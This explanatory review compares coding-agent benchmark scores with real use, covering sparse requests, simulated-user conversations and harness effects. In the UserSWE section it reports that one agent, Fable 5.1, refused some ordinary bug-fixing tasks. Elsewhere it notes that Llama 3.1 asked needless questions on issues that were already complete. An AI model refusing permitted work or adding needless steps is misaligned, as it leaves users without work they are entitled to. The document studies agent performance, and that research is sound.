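| Desired behaviour | It should return `None`, so that the website can offer another day. | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps | Book every slot on 3 March, then call `next_slot("2026-03-03")`. | 8.9% | 66.9% |
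| Environment | Library version 2.4, Python 3.12, Ubuntu. | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | Two customers reported this on Monday. | 26.9% | 47.8% |

The reduced version of this report keeps only the problem statement, worded the way people write to agents: "`next_slot` crashes with an IndexError when the day's fully booked, fix it."

A request for a new feature can include a problem statement (the feature the person wants), the motivation for it, and additional information. Motivation appears in 8.9% of real feature requests and 96.1% of benchmark ones.

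The real requests came from 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. Kim and colleagues took only the opening prompt of each session, because a SWE-bench agent gets a single message, and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. They then removed 871 that the user had not typed or that made no sense alone, such as a bare link to an issue. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 classified the contents of the remaining 718 prompts and of 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

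Eighty-eight percent of the real requests contained either a problem statement alone or a problem statement with some additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. About 87% of real requests were written in casual language and half contained commands, whereas 94% of benchmark descriptions were formal and most consisted of statements.

Real requests differed from benchmark tasks much less in length than in content. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for four well-known benchmarks. These counts include error messages, so a long request may be mostly pasted output. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes an extreme case from CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark, in which the task consists of a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) and the word "fix".

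The 88% covers only what people type, but agents often receive other input. The prompts that Kim and colleagues removed included 542 written by a language model. Nearly all of these were plans from Claude Code's planning mode, in which the agent drafts a plan for the user to approve before coding starts. Removing them makes sense in a study of how people write, but an agent that starts from an approved plan may have plenty of detail. If all 542 prompts contained everything the agent needed, sparse requests would make up about half of the combined set.

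### The same task with less information

Real sessions and SWE-bench differ in their tasks as well as their requests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of sparse requests. Kim and colleagues therefore varied only the request and kept each task's code, reference patch and hidden tests the same. They took descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and Pro and had GPT-5.4 sort each sentence, unchanged, into the taxonomy. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the text in a casual style, leaving code, error messages and file paths alone. The researchers could combine these pieces to create versions of each task with any combination of information.

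This works only if the original description has every type of information. Of the 1,229 tasks, 302 had all of them, and another 101, all bug reports, lacked only the environment, which Kim and colleagues filled in from the container. They then removed 22 tasks in which a second language model found sentences in the wrong category. This left 381 task families, 192 for bug fixes and 189 for features. These are somewhat harder than the tasks left out, with DeepSeek V4 Pro resolving 53.9% of them in their original form, compared with 63.0% of the rest.

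The main test used one sparse version from each family, and about a quarter of these included additional information to match SWE-chat. Seven models attempted each original and sparse version three times, using the same simple harness with at most 100 steps per task.

| Model | Original (%) | Sparse (%) | Change, all tasks | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
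| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Every model resolved fewer tasks. The average drop was 6.4 percentage points (range 4.0 to 8.0), or roughly one in seven of the tasks a model had resolved before. (The changes come from unrounded rates, so they can differ by 0.1 from the figures beside them.) The resolution rate fell by an average of 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features. The agents did little extra work to make up for what was missing. Six of the seven took more steps, but only 1.8% more on average.

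The ranking changed slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second and the other six models kept their order, for a rank correlation of 0.89. The models in second to fifth place had started within 1.7 points of one another, so small changes in score could reorder them. Kim and colleagues tested one of the swaps and found that MiMo V2.5 Pro had gained 3.7 points on Qwen3.7 Plus, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 7.3. With 21 possible pairs among the seven models, one interval that comes this close to zero is weak evidence that the order really changed. The change could still matter to a buyer, because Qwen3.7 Plus cost about 2.5 times as much per task and was no better on sparse requests.

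### Which information matters

To find out which missing information lowered performance, Kim and colleagues removed one type at a time from the reports and reran four of the models. On bug fixes, the four averaged about 56% with the original reports. Rewriting the reports in a casual style made no difference on average. Removing the additional information, the environment and the reproduction steps lowered the average to 54%, and none of these removals caused a significant loss for any model. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered the average by 8.0 points, to 46%. Each model lost between 7.1 and 8.9 points at this step, and all four losses were significant.

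The order of removal might have affected the results, so Kim and colleagues also tested descriptions of the desired behaviour in combination with other types of information, using the two DeepSeek models. The descriptions helped in every combination. In the booking example, the phrase "it should return `None`" would help an agent more than the steps for reproducing the crash. Agents may work out those steps from the code, although Kim and colleagues note that the steps could still matter for particular bugs.

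Motivation had a smaller and less consistent effect on feature requests. Removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped 7.1 points, while the other three models dropped between 1.8 and 2.8, which could be due to chance. The problem statement in a feature request already includes what the person wants, so other sentences probably add less.

The style of a request had no significant effect in any of eight comparisons. On feature requests, models scored 1.8 points lower on average with the casual versions, and one model scored 3.9 points lower. With fewer than 200 tasks of each type, a small effect may have gone undetected, but a large one seems unlikely, so developers have little reason to polish the grammar of their requests.

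### Did the agents fail, or did the tests?

In the booking example, an agent that receives only the reduced request could reasonably stop the crash by returning `None`, returning the first free slot on the next day, or raising a clearer error. The hidden test accepts only `None`. If every other search function in the library returns `None` when it finds nothing, a careful agent could infer the right behavior from the code, and failing to do so shows a real weakness. If the library has no such convention, the user might accept any of the three fixes, but the test would still reject two of them, so a lower score would reflect the grading rather than a weakness in the agent.

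Some of the 8-point loss probably comes from grading, because Deng and colleagues based the list of requirements in each SWE-bench Pro task on the hidden tests. Kim and colleagues merged this list into the description before sorting its sentences. For bugs from SWE-bench Pro, the "desired behaviour" can therefore state exactly what the tests check, and removing it takes that information away. At least 45% of the 381 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, because at least that share are in languages other than Python and SWE-bench Verified has only Python. Verified tasks have a milder version of the same problem, because the developers who screened them for OpenAI judged whether the tests were fair to someone who had read the whole issue.

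Deng and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, when they withheld the requirements and the list of function and class names that the tests expect. They attributed the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, but they did not measure how many of the rejected solutions were valid, so some of it could be due to the models failing to understand the task. Kim and colleagues kept the list of names, which protects an agent from failing because it gave a function a different name. That may be one reason the scores in their study fell less.

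For feature requests, by contrast, the small drop of 3.7 points may understate the effect of a truly brief request. The sorting instructions define a feature request's problem statement as the proposed change "or desired behavior", so much of the test-based list probably ended up there and stayed in the reduced version. A person asking for a feature in one line would not supply a list like that. At least 121 of the 189 feature requests come from SWE-bench Pro, because SWE-bench Verified contains only 68.

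Kim and colleagues report no review of the patches that failed, so nobody knows how much of the 6.4 points is due to the agents and how much to the tests. A direct way to find out would be to ask developers who have read only the short request whether they would accept those patches. Jain describes the same difficulty at Cursor. Most requests allow many valid solutions, and benchmark builders either penalise some of them or add requirements that no user wrote. Cursor keeps the short requests and has agents grade the solutions, which avoids fixed tests but relies on the agents' judgement.

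### Would stronger models lose less?

The seven models tested in RealSWE were not the strongest available, and Kim and colleagues say their results may not extend to systems such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A stronger model might read more of the code and guess better. Lu and colleagues, who built FrontierCode, argue that leading models need far less guidance than existing benchmarks give them. The RealSWE results show no sign that stronger models need less guidance. The strongest of the seven, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lost 15% of the tasks it had resolved before, and the weakest, MiniMax M3, lost 12%. But these models score between 34% and 54%, and the trend may not continue among models that score 90%.

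*SWE-sweep* (2026) tested a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with much less information than any RealSWE request contains. The model had to find and fix many bugs in a codebase without any reports, and it fixed 2.9% of them. It fixed 19.2% when told exactly which lines the reference patches had changed but not what the bugs were, and 75.3% when the prompt included information from the original issue reports. So even a strong model depends heavily on being told what is wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much the fix rate would fall if the reports described the problem but left out the desired behaviour.

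Scores on CursorBench, whose tasks are deliberately brief and ambiguous, are also lower than scores on public benchmarks. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's own Composer 2 model scores 61.3% on CursorBench and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 58.2% and 75.8%. On CursorBench 4.1, Cursor lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon first at 65.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.3%. The gaps between CursorBench and SWE-bench Multilingual are wider than those in RealSWE, but they can't be attributed to the wording of the requests, because CursorBench also has larger changes, different codebases and a different grading method, any of which could lower a score.

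### Why 6.4 points is not a bound on the field gap

The field gap is the difference between an agent's benchmark score and its success rate at work. RealSWE changes only one of the things that contribute to this gap, the opening request. Some of the other differences make agents do worse at work and others make them do better, so RealSWE's result can't be read as a lower or upper bound on the whole gap.

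Several things could make the real gap smaller than 6.4 points. Users would accept some of the patches that the tests rejected. They can also answer questions or correct a first attempt, but RealSWE had no user to do either. The sample probably exaggerates the loss on bug fixes, because every bug report in it stated a desired behaviour that could be removed, whereas about a quarter of the reports in the source benchmarks never stated one. The sparse versions also represent all real requests, though 12% of real requests contained more information. If those 12% lost nothing, the average loss would be 0.88 × 6.4, or 5.6 points.

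Other differences could make the gap larger. The taxonomy records whether a request has a problem statement, but not how good it is, so "The login thing is broken again" would count. RealSWE's problem statements come from GitHub issues written for strangers, and the model that rewrote them had instructions to preserve every technical detail, so even a sparse RealSWE request is probably clearer than many real ones. The tasks are also limited to bug fixes and features with a known solution. They don't include requests to understand code or run Git commands, or developers who change their minds halfway through. Finally, a colleague might not merge a patch even if it passes the tests.

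Suppose an agent solves 50% of the original tasks but only 43.6% when the requests are sparse. If users' corrections then helped it solve another 10% of all tasks, its success rate at work would be 53.6%, and the benchmark would have understated its performance. If users made no corrections and reviewers rejected patches that passed the tests on 15% of all tasks, its success rate would be 28.6%. That would be 21.4 points below its benchmark score, more than three times the 6.4-point gap that RealSWE measured.

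## What changes when requirements arrive in conversation?

RealSWE's agents had no one to ask when a request left something out. In conversation, an agent could ask what `next_slot` should do on a fully booked day and learn that it should return `None`.

Conversation also makes the work harder. The agent has to notice when information is missing, ask for it in a way the user can answer, and change code it has already written. Suppose the user reviews the fix and says that `next_slot` should also skip public holidays, then two messages later asks for a different date format. An agent that gets the format right but drops the holiday rule has failed, even if it would have handled both requirements had the user given them in a single message. A closed-world benchmark measures neither this added difficulty nor the help that conversation provides.

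To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to give the same agent the same tasks with the same tests, once in a single message and once in conversation. Some benchmarks run conversations without this comparison, so they show how well agents do in conversation but not how much the conversation changed their scores.

### Do agents ask, and do the answers help?

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as short summaries. They told it to leave out enough detail that an agent could not solve the task from the summary. The summaries kept about 18% of the original words on average and lost most of the code and error messages.

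Agents were given the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o also played this user, and it had the full issue, the developers' comments on it and a list of the files to change. If these didn't contain the answer, it replied that it didn't have the information.

All six models resolved more tasks when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, but none did as well as it did with the full issue. With questions allowed, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the full issue, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

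These percentages compare each model's score after asking with its full-issue score, which is different from the share of the loss that the answers recovered. An agent that scores 50% with the full issue, 30% with the summary and 40% after asking has reached 80% of its full-issue score but regained only half of the 20 points it lost. The published figures set an upper limit on the recovered share, because no model's score rose by more than 74% when it could ask. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue score after asking, so its summary-only score must have been at least 0.89 / 1.74, or 51%, of its full-issue score. The answers it received therefore recovered at most 38 of the 49 points lost, or 78%. The same calculation gives at most 63% for Sonnet 3.5.

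Even these results depended on a prompt telling the agents that the user was holding back details and that they should ask for them. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents a random mix of full issues and summaries and let them decide whether to ask. With a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the summaries, and Sonnet 3.5 asked none about 81%. When the prompt stressed that success depended on having every detail, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about only 18% of the summaries and asked needlessly about 3% of the full issues.

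Stronger prompts did not help every model. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three prompts. Llama 3.1, under the two stronger prompts, asked questions about more than 90% of the issues that were already complete.

The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first, then asked about four questions on behaviour they couldn't work out from it. When the harness forced Qwen 3 Coder to ask, it immediately asked six questions, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user wouldn't know.

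All six models date from 2024 and 2025. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another version of SWE-bench Verified with incomplete issues. Their system used separate agents to detect missing information and to write code. It resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent, and came much closer to the score of an agent with full instructions. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Both setups used the same model, so at least some of the failure to ask seems to come from how people set up the agent.

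The problem remains unsolved, though. *CONTRA* (2026), which introduces a rival method, reports that both this system and simple prompting often missed necessary questions. The rival method found more of them with four models, including GPT-5.5, under a limit of five questions per task. In everyday use, the agents in SWE-chat also seldom stopped to ask.

### When the user reveals requirements one at a time

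The simulated user in Ambig-SWE waits for questions, while the one in *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes the lead. *SWE-INTERACT* uses 75 hand-picked tasks with many requirements, 25 each from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas. Its simulated user has the complete instructions and behaves like the "expert nitpicker" of SWE-chat, who writes short, direct messages and cares about exact details.

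The user opens with a brief, incomplete description. The agent explores the code and proposes a plan, the user comments on it, and the agent commits a first version. The user then inspects the changes with its own search commands and replies with a correction or a new requirement. This continues until the user has shared every requirement and the agent submits its work, which is graded with the original task's tests and rubrics.

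In one session, the agent had to write code that let several independent data streams share a network connection. The user began with a vague request, then asked in turn for a constructor that also returns an error, different configuration settings, six counters with exact names, a change to the method for opening streams, and a missing method for identifying them.

Raghavendra and colleagues ran the single-message versions once and the conversations twice, with a different model playing the user each time.

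| Model | Single message (%) | Conversation (%) | Change (points) | Steps compared with single message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 26.7 | −24.0 | 3.2× |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 24.7 | −23.3 | 3.9× |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | −12.0 | 3.0× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 14.7 | −10.7 | 1.7× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 18.8 | −2.5 | 3.3× |

The two best models solved only about half as many tasks in conversation as from a single message, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Sonnet 4.6's drop was about two tasks and could easily be chance. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 29 points to 12, so the single-message scores greatly overstated the leaders' advantage in conversation. Sonnet 4.6 also rose from last place to third, but the order of the bottom three is uncertain because they were within about four points of each other in conversation.

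Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs. Coding mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misread requirements made up 14%. About 12% were for benchmark faults, where the simulated user never mentioned something the agent needed to know. If 12% of Opus 4.8's failures were counted as successes, it would score about 35.5%, still well below its 50.7% on the single-message versions.

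The stronger agents learned most of what the user wanted. By the end, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of a task's goals on average, as judged by a language model that checked each committed version against a list of those goals. But one forgotten or badly implemented requirement is enough to fail a task. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted after the user's first correction, before receiving the rest.

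### Is the conversation itself to blame?

SWE-INTERACT compares the same tasks, so its conversational setup caused the drop. But that setup changes several things at once, and a second experiment suggests that the slow release of requirements is not the most important. In that experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the nitpicking user with a neutral one that gives the requirements when the agent asks. In the example they print, this user gives nearly the whole specification in its first message.

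When the same model played both users, Opus 4.8 scored 29.3% with the neutral user and 22.7% with the nitpicker, while GPT-5.5 scored 29.3% and 25.3%. Even with the neutral user, they scored 21 and 19 points below their respective single-message results, so most of the loss came from something common to both conversations. One possible cause is that the simulated user restates the instructions in its own words and may omit or change an exact name or limit that the tests check. The extra work of planning, consulting the user and committing revisions could also lead to mistakes.

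*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) replaced the simulated user with prewritten messages. A language model split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro task descriptions into three messages, and was instructed to keep every requirement, add none and copy technical details exactly. The agent received the messages in a fixed order and worked on each before seeing the next. The hidden tests stayed the same.

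Four models each attempted the single-message and three-message versions three times. Splitting the task roughly doubled the cost but did not consistently raise or lower the resolution rate. Most differences between the versions were about as large as those between repeated runs of the same version. Slinko and colleagues did no significance tests, so they may have missed a small effect, but a loss of half the tasks would have been obvious.

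An agent can therefore receive a task over several messages without doing much worse, at least when no information is lost. The result doesn't contradict SWE-INTERACT, which used different models, harder tasks and longer conversations. The three messages also follow a script, so the agent never gets feedback that its last attempt was wrong.

### Replaying real sessions and counting turns

Invented conversations may unfold differently from real ones. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore started from 11,260 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, about half of them from SWE-chat. The researchers kept a session only if they could restore the code and check the outcome, which left 109 tasks, or about 1%. That selection favours users with clear goals.

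The researchers recorded what each user wanted and what had prompted each comment, rather than replaying the messages word for word, because a new agent may not make the mistake the user was complaining about. After every turn, a simulated user compares this record with the agent's latest work and either sends a message or stays silent. A language model then grades the final code against a rubric.

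In SWE-Together, Claude Opus 4.8 passed in 63% of runs and needed an average of 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax-2.7 passed in 40% and needed 2.17. A hint that something may be wrong counts as a fifth of a correction. Across seven models, the correlation between pass rate and number of corrections was −0.92, partly because the user is designed to step in when the work goes off track. The count is still useful to a buyer, because two agents can produce equally good code while taking up different amounts of a developer's time. SWE-Together has no single-message versions of its tasks, so its pass rates don't show whether conversation helped or hurt.

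*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) runs the tests after every turn to measure how quickly agents reach a solution. The benchmark has 72 bug-fixing tasks, 22 of which contain two linked issues. Agents get up to five turns for a single issue and up to eight for a pair.

The simulated user's way of speaking changes during a session, following patterns found in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. For example, if the dates in an exported file are a day early because the code converts the time zone twice, the user might first complain that the export "looks off", then blame the template, and only later describe the problem accurately.

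The table shows the share of tasks that four of the eleven agents had resolved after a given number of turns.

| Agent | 1 turn (%) | 2 turns (%) | 4 turns (%) | 8 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 80.6 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 70.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-6-Astra ranked ninth of the eleven agents after one turn and first after eight, so a ranking taken after one turn would have underrated it. Its final lead over Opus 5 and Grok-4.6 is a single task, so the order at the top could easily change. Fable 5.1's score counts the tasks it refused as failures.

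The rising scores don't prove that conversation makes agents better at a task. Scores after one turn are low partly because the opening message is incomplete and, in the paired tasks, the second issue comes up only later. The simulated user also uses the hidden test results to choose what to say next, and those tests can catch bugs that a person trying out the software might not notice.

Wu, Luo and colleagues also gave the same four agents 42 single-message tasks, and Fable 5.1 came first with 78.6%. Those tasks were different from the UserSWE tasks, so the gap between that score and Fable 5.1's UserSWE results doesn't measure the effect of conversation either.

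### Sessions that change direction

These benchmarks mostly have the agent change code from start to finish, but developers often switch between kinds of work. Slinko and colleagues at the software company JetBrains studied 4,782 sessions from its code editors. About half had a single user message, and a third had at least three. Bug fixes and new features made up 45% of messages, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

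In the longer sessions, a developer might ask for a feature, then ask how some existing code works, then plan the next change and request a review. A language model sorted the messages into 16 types. Three such models agreed on 76% of labels, so the share of each type is approximate.

The mix of requests also varies between users. Requests to run commands and make plans dominated the longer SWE-chat sessions, while the SpecStory sessions looked more like those from JetBrains. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone. They want benchmark builders to name their target users, measure how those users work and match the benchmark to them.

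As a first step, they added questions about the code to their three-message tasks. Four models answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly, and adding the questions did not consistently raise or lower the share of tasks the models resolved. Planning and code review are also common in the JetBrains sessions, but it is unclear how a program could grade them.

Dialogue SWE-Bench, by Brendan King and Jeffrey Flanigan (2026), withholds requirements until the agent asks for them, as Ambig-SWE does. Work can also involve finding out who knows what. SWE-CoWork, by Xinping Lei and others (November 2026), splits the requirements among simulated colleagues, so no single person can give the agent the whole task.

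### Are simulated users like real ones?

A language model that plays the user may be more patient, better informed or more consistent than a person. The most direct tests of this come from customer service. In the benchmark τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer and uses the company's tools, and a program then checks whether the database is in the right state.

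Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models they tried as customers than it did with people. These simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and stay polite when things went wrong. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote and 1% of what GPT-4o wrote.

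Making a simulated user more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told one model playing the user to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more lifelike, but the agent's success rates with it moved further from its success rates with people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that tests with simulated customers can overstate or understate an agent's success rate. The study used 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. This selection fixed the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%.

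The averages differ little, but the differences are larger when tasks are grouped by difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Chance probably explains some of this, because Seshadri and colleagues set each task's difficulty from five runs, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated.

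The agent's success rate also differed between user groups, at 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Even a perfect imitation of one group could therefore give misleading results for another.

In both studies, people acted out written instructions instead of pursuing their own goals. Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to coding, where the user can often read the agent's work and may know the project well.

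In a small test in SWE-Together, four people looked at pairs of coding sessions on the same task, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they did little or no better than guessing. Although the simulated users were hard to tell from real ones, they conveyed only 71% to 74% of what the original users had asked for, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues' own measure.

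If simulated users raised every agent's score by the same amount, the ranking would still be right. Neither customer-service study could test this, because each used only one agent with people. The available coding comparisons are between one simulated user and another. In SWE-INTERACT, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7% when Opus 4.7 played the user, but lost by 30.7% to 24.0% when GPT-5.5 also played the user. As the user, GPT-5.5 inspected the agent's work about five times as often as Opus 4.7 did and spread its requirements over more messages, which may have suited Opus 4.8. However, each score comes from one run of 75 tasks, so the leads were only two and five tasks, and the reversal could be chance.

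In UserSWE, Wu, Luo and colleagues tested four agents on 50 matched tasks, both with their changeable user and with an ideal one, who always describes the symptom clearly and suggests the right cause. Fewer than 1% of the recorded sessions stayed that clear and correct for five turns. An agent scores 1 for solving a task in one turn, 0.2 for solving it in five and 0 for failing.

When the changeable user replaced the ideal one, GPT-6-Astra's average fell from 0.656 to 0.580 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.688 to 0.668, while Kimi-K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470. The four agents kept their order, but Opus 5's lead over GPT-6-Astra grew from 0.032 to 0.088. A buyer who relied on the ideal-user results would have picked the same agent but underestimated its lead.

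To keep testing affordable, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to rank many agents, then checking the ranking by having people work with the agents on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For coding agents, those people would need to be developers who can judge the work and object to it.

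## How much of a score comes from tools and setup?

RealSWE gave every model the same simple harness and 100-step limit. A developer who picks one of those models may run it in a commercial product with different tools, on a machine with less memory, or with access to company documentation that no benchmark includes. A benchmark score measures a whole system: the model, harness, tools, computing limits, effort setting (how much the model reasons before it acts) and number of attempts. Anyone who applies the score to a different system needs to know roughly how much each part matters.

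### How the setup can decide one task

One Terminal-Bench task is to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python libraries for data science, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). This works when there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, and the agent fails before writing any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. The memory limit can therefore affect which model does better on this task.

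The harness controls what input the model receives and what happens when something goes wrong. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three widely used harnesses. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, keeps the whole conversation and stops when it no longer fits in the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, this ended 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history instead and lost at most one attempt to the context limit. When a single reply reaches its length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. On a larger set of tasks, 34 OpenCode attempts with the same model ended at the reply limit, and 33 of them failed.

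Tools matter most when the agent has no substitute for them. An agent that can't download packages can't install a missing library, even if it has diagnosed the bug correctly. A higher effort setting can raise or lower a score, since more reasoning may catch a mistake but also uses up time and tokens. The effect can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in a smaller Qwen model, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by two or three points in the other two harnesses.

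The number of attempts can change a score even when everything else stays the same. An agent that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, and a 3% chance of solving it all five times. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Like any pass@k figure, the 52.9% assumes that someone can pick out a correct patch from the five attempts.

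### How much difference does the harness make?

The best-known score gaps between setups come from leaderboards. Gorinova and colleagues list nine Terminal-Bench entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores range from 58.0% with Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, to 79.8% with another harness, ForgeCode. The margins of error are 2.9 and 1.6 points, respectively, so chance can't explain the 21.8-point gap.

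Leaderboard entries aren't a controlled experiment, though. Companies choose what to submit and when, they can tune a harness to the benchmark's tasks, and they may use different effort settings. So the gap shows how far apart two systems with the same model can score, but not how much the harness alone contributed. Gorinova and colleagues all work for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents and benefits from the view that the software around a model matters, but the scores come from a public leaderboard.

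Liu and Han ran a controlled comparison and found much smaller effects. They tested seven models in all three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 447 others, with no internet access. They also repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. On the hard tasks, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same agent. Switching the model changed 26%. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. In eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, the difference was reliably within five points.

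The exceptions depended on the model, so a harness that outscores others with one model may trail them with another. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably partly because of the cut-off replies. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than two points above it on the larger set.

In other comparisons, the difference in scores ranges from almost zero to nearly 30 points. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tested OpenAI's models in two harnesses for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected published results.

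| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% (R2E-Gym) | 63.5% (nano-agent) | 28.6 | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-bench Pro | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex) | 14.7 | CAIS |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex) | 4.2 | CAIS |
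| Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified (391 tasks) | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 95.1% (Claude Code) | 2.0 | Liu and Han |

Some of the large gaps probably reflect a bad fit between a harness and a model or benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The harness also matters more under tight limits. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, restricted a model's context window to about 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The model solved 43 of 169 tasks when the harness supplied the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool output and stepped in if the agent got stuck. Two mainstream harnesses with ample context and proper connections will usually score within a few points of each other, but a buyer can't assume this for an untested pairing.

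The harness can also change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI reports 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and Anthropic reports 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. When CAIS ran both in Terminus-2, which gives the agent only a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 led 56.7% to 50.5%. CAIS also hid the repositories' history and blocked GitHub, so the harness may not be the only cause. Bjarnason and colleagues found a similar shift in ten-run averages, with fewer other possible explanations. Devstral-2 tied with DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the harness used to train DeepSWE-preview, but led it by 32 points in nano-agent, which was not used to train either model.

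Zhang and colleagues argue that, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often affects scores on long tasks more than the model does. They say that testing several models with the same set of harnesses could prove them wrong. Liu and Han ran such an experiment and found that the model mattered more. However, their models solved between about 11 and 38 of the 45 hard tasks, so they were not of similar ability. When leading models finish one task apart, as on SWE-bench Verified, a two-point harness effect could change their ranking.

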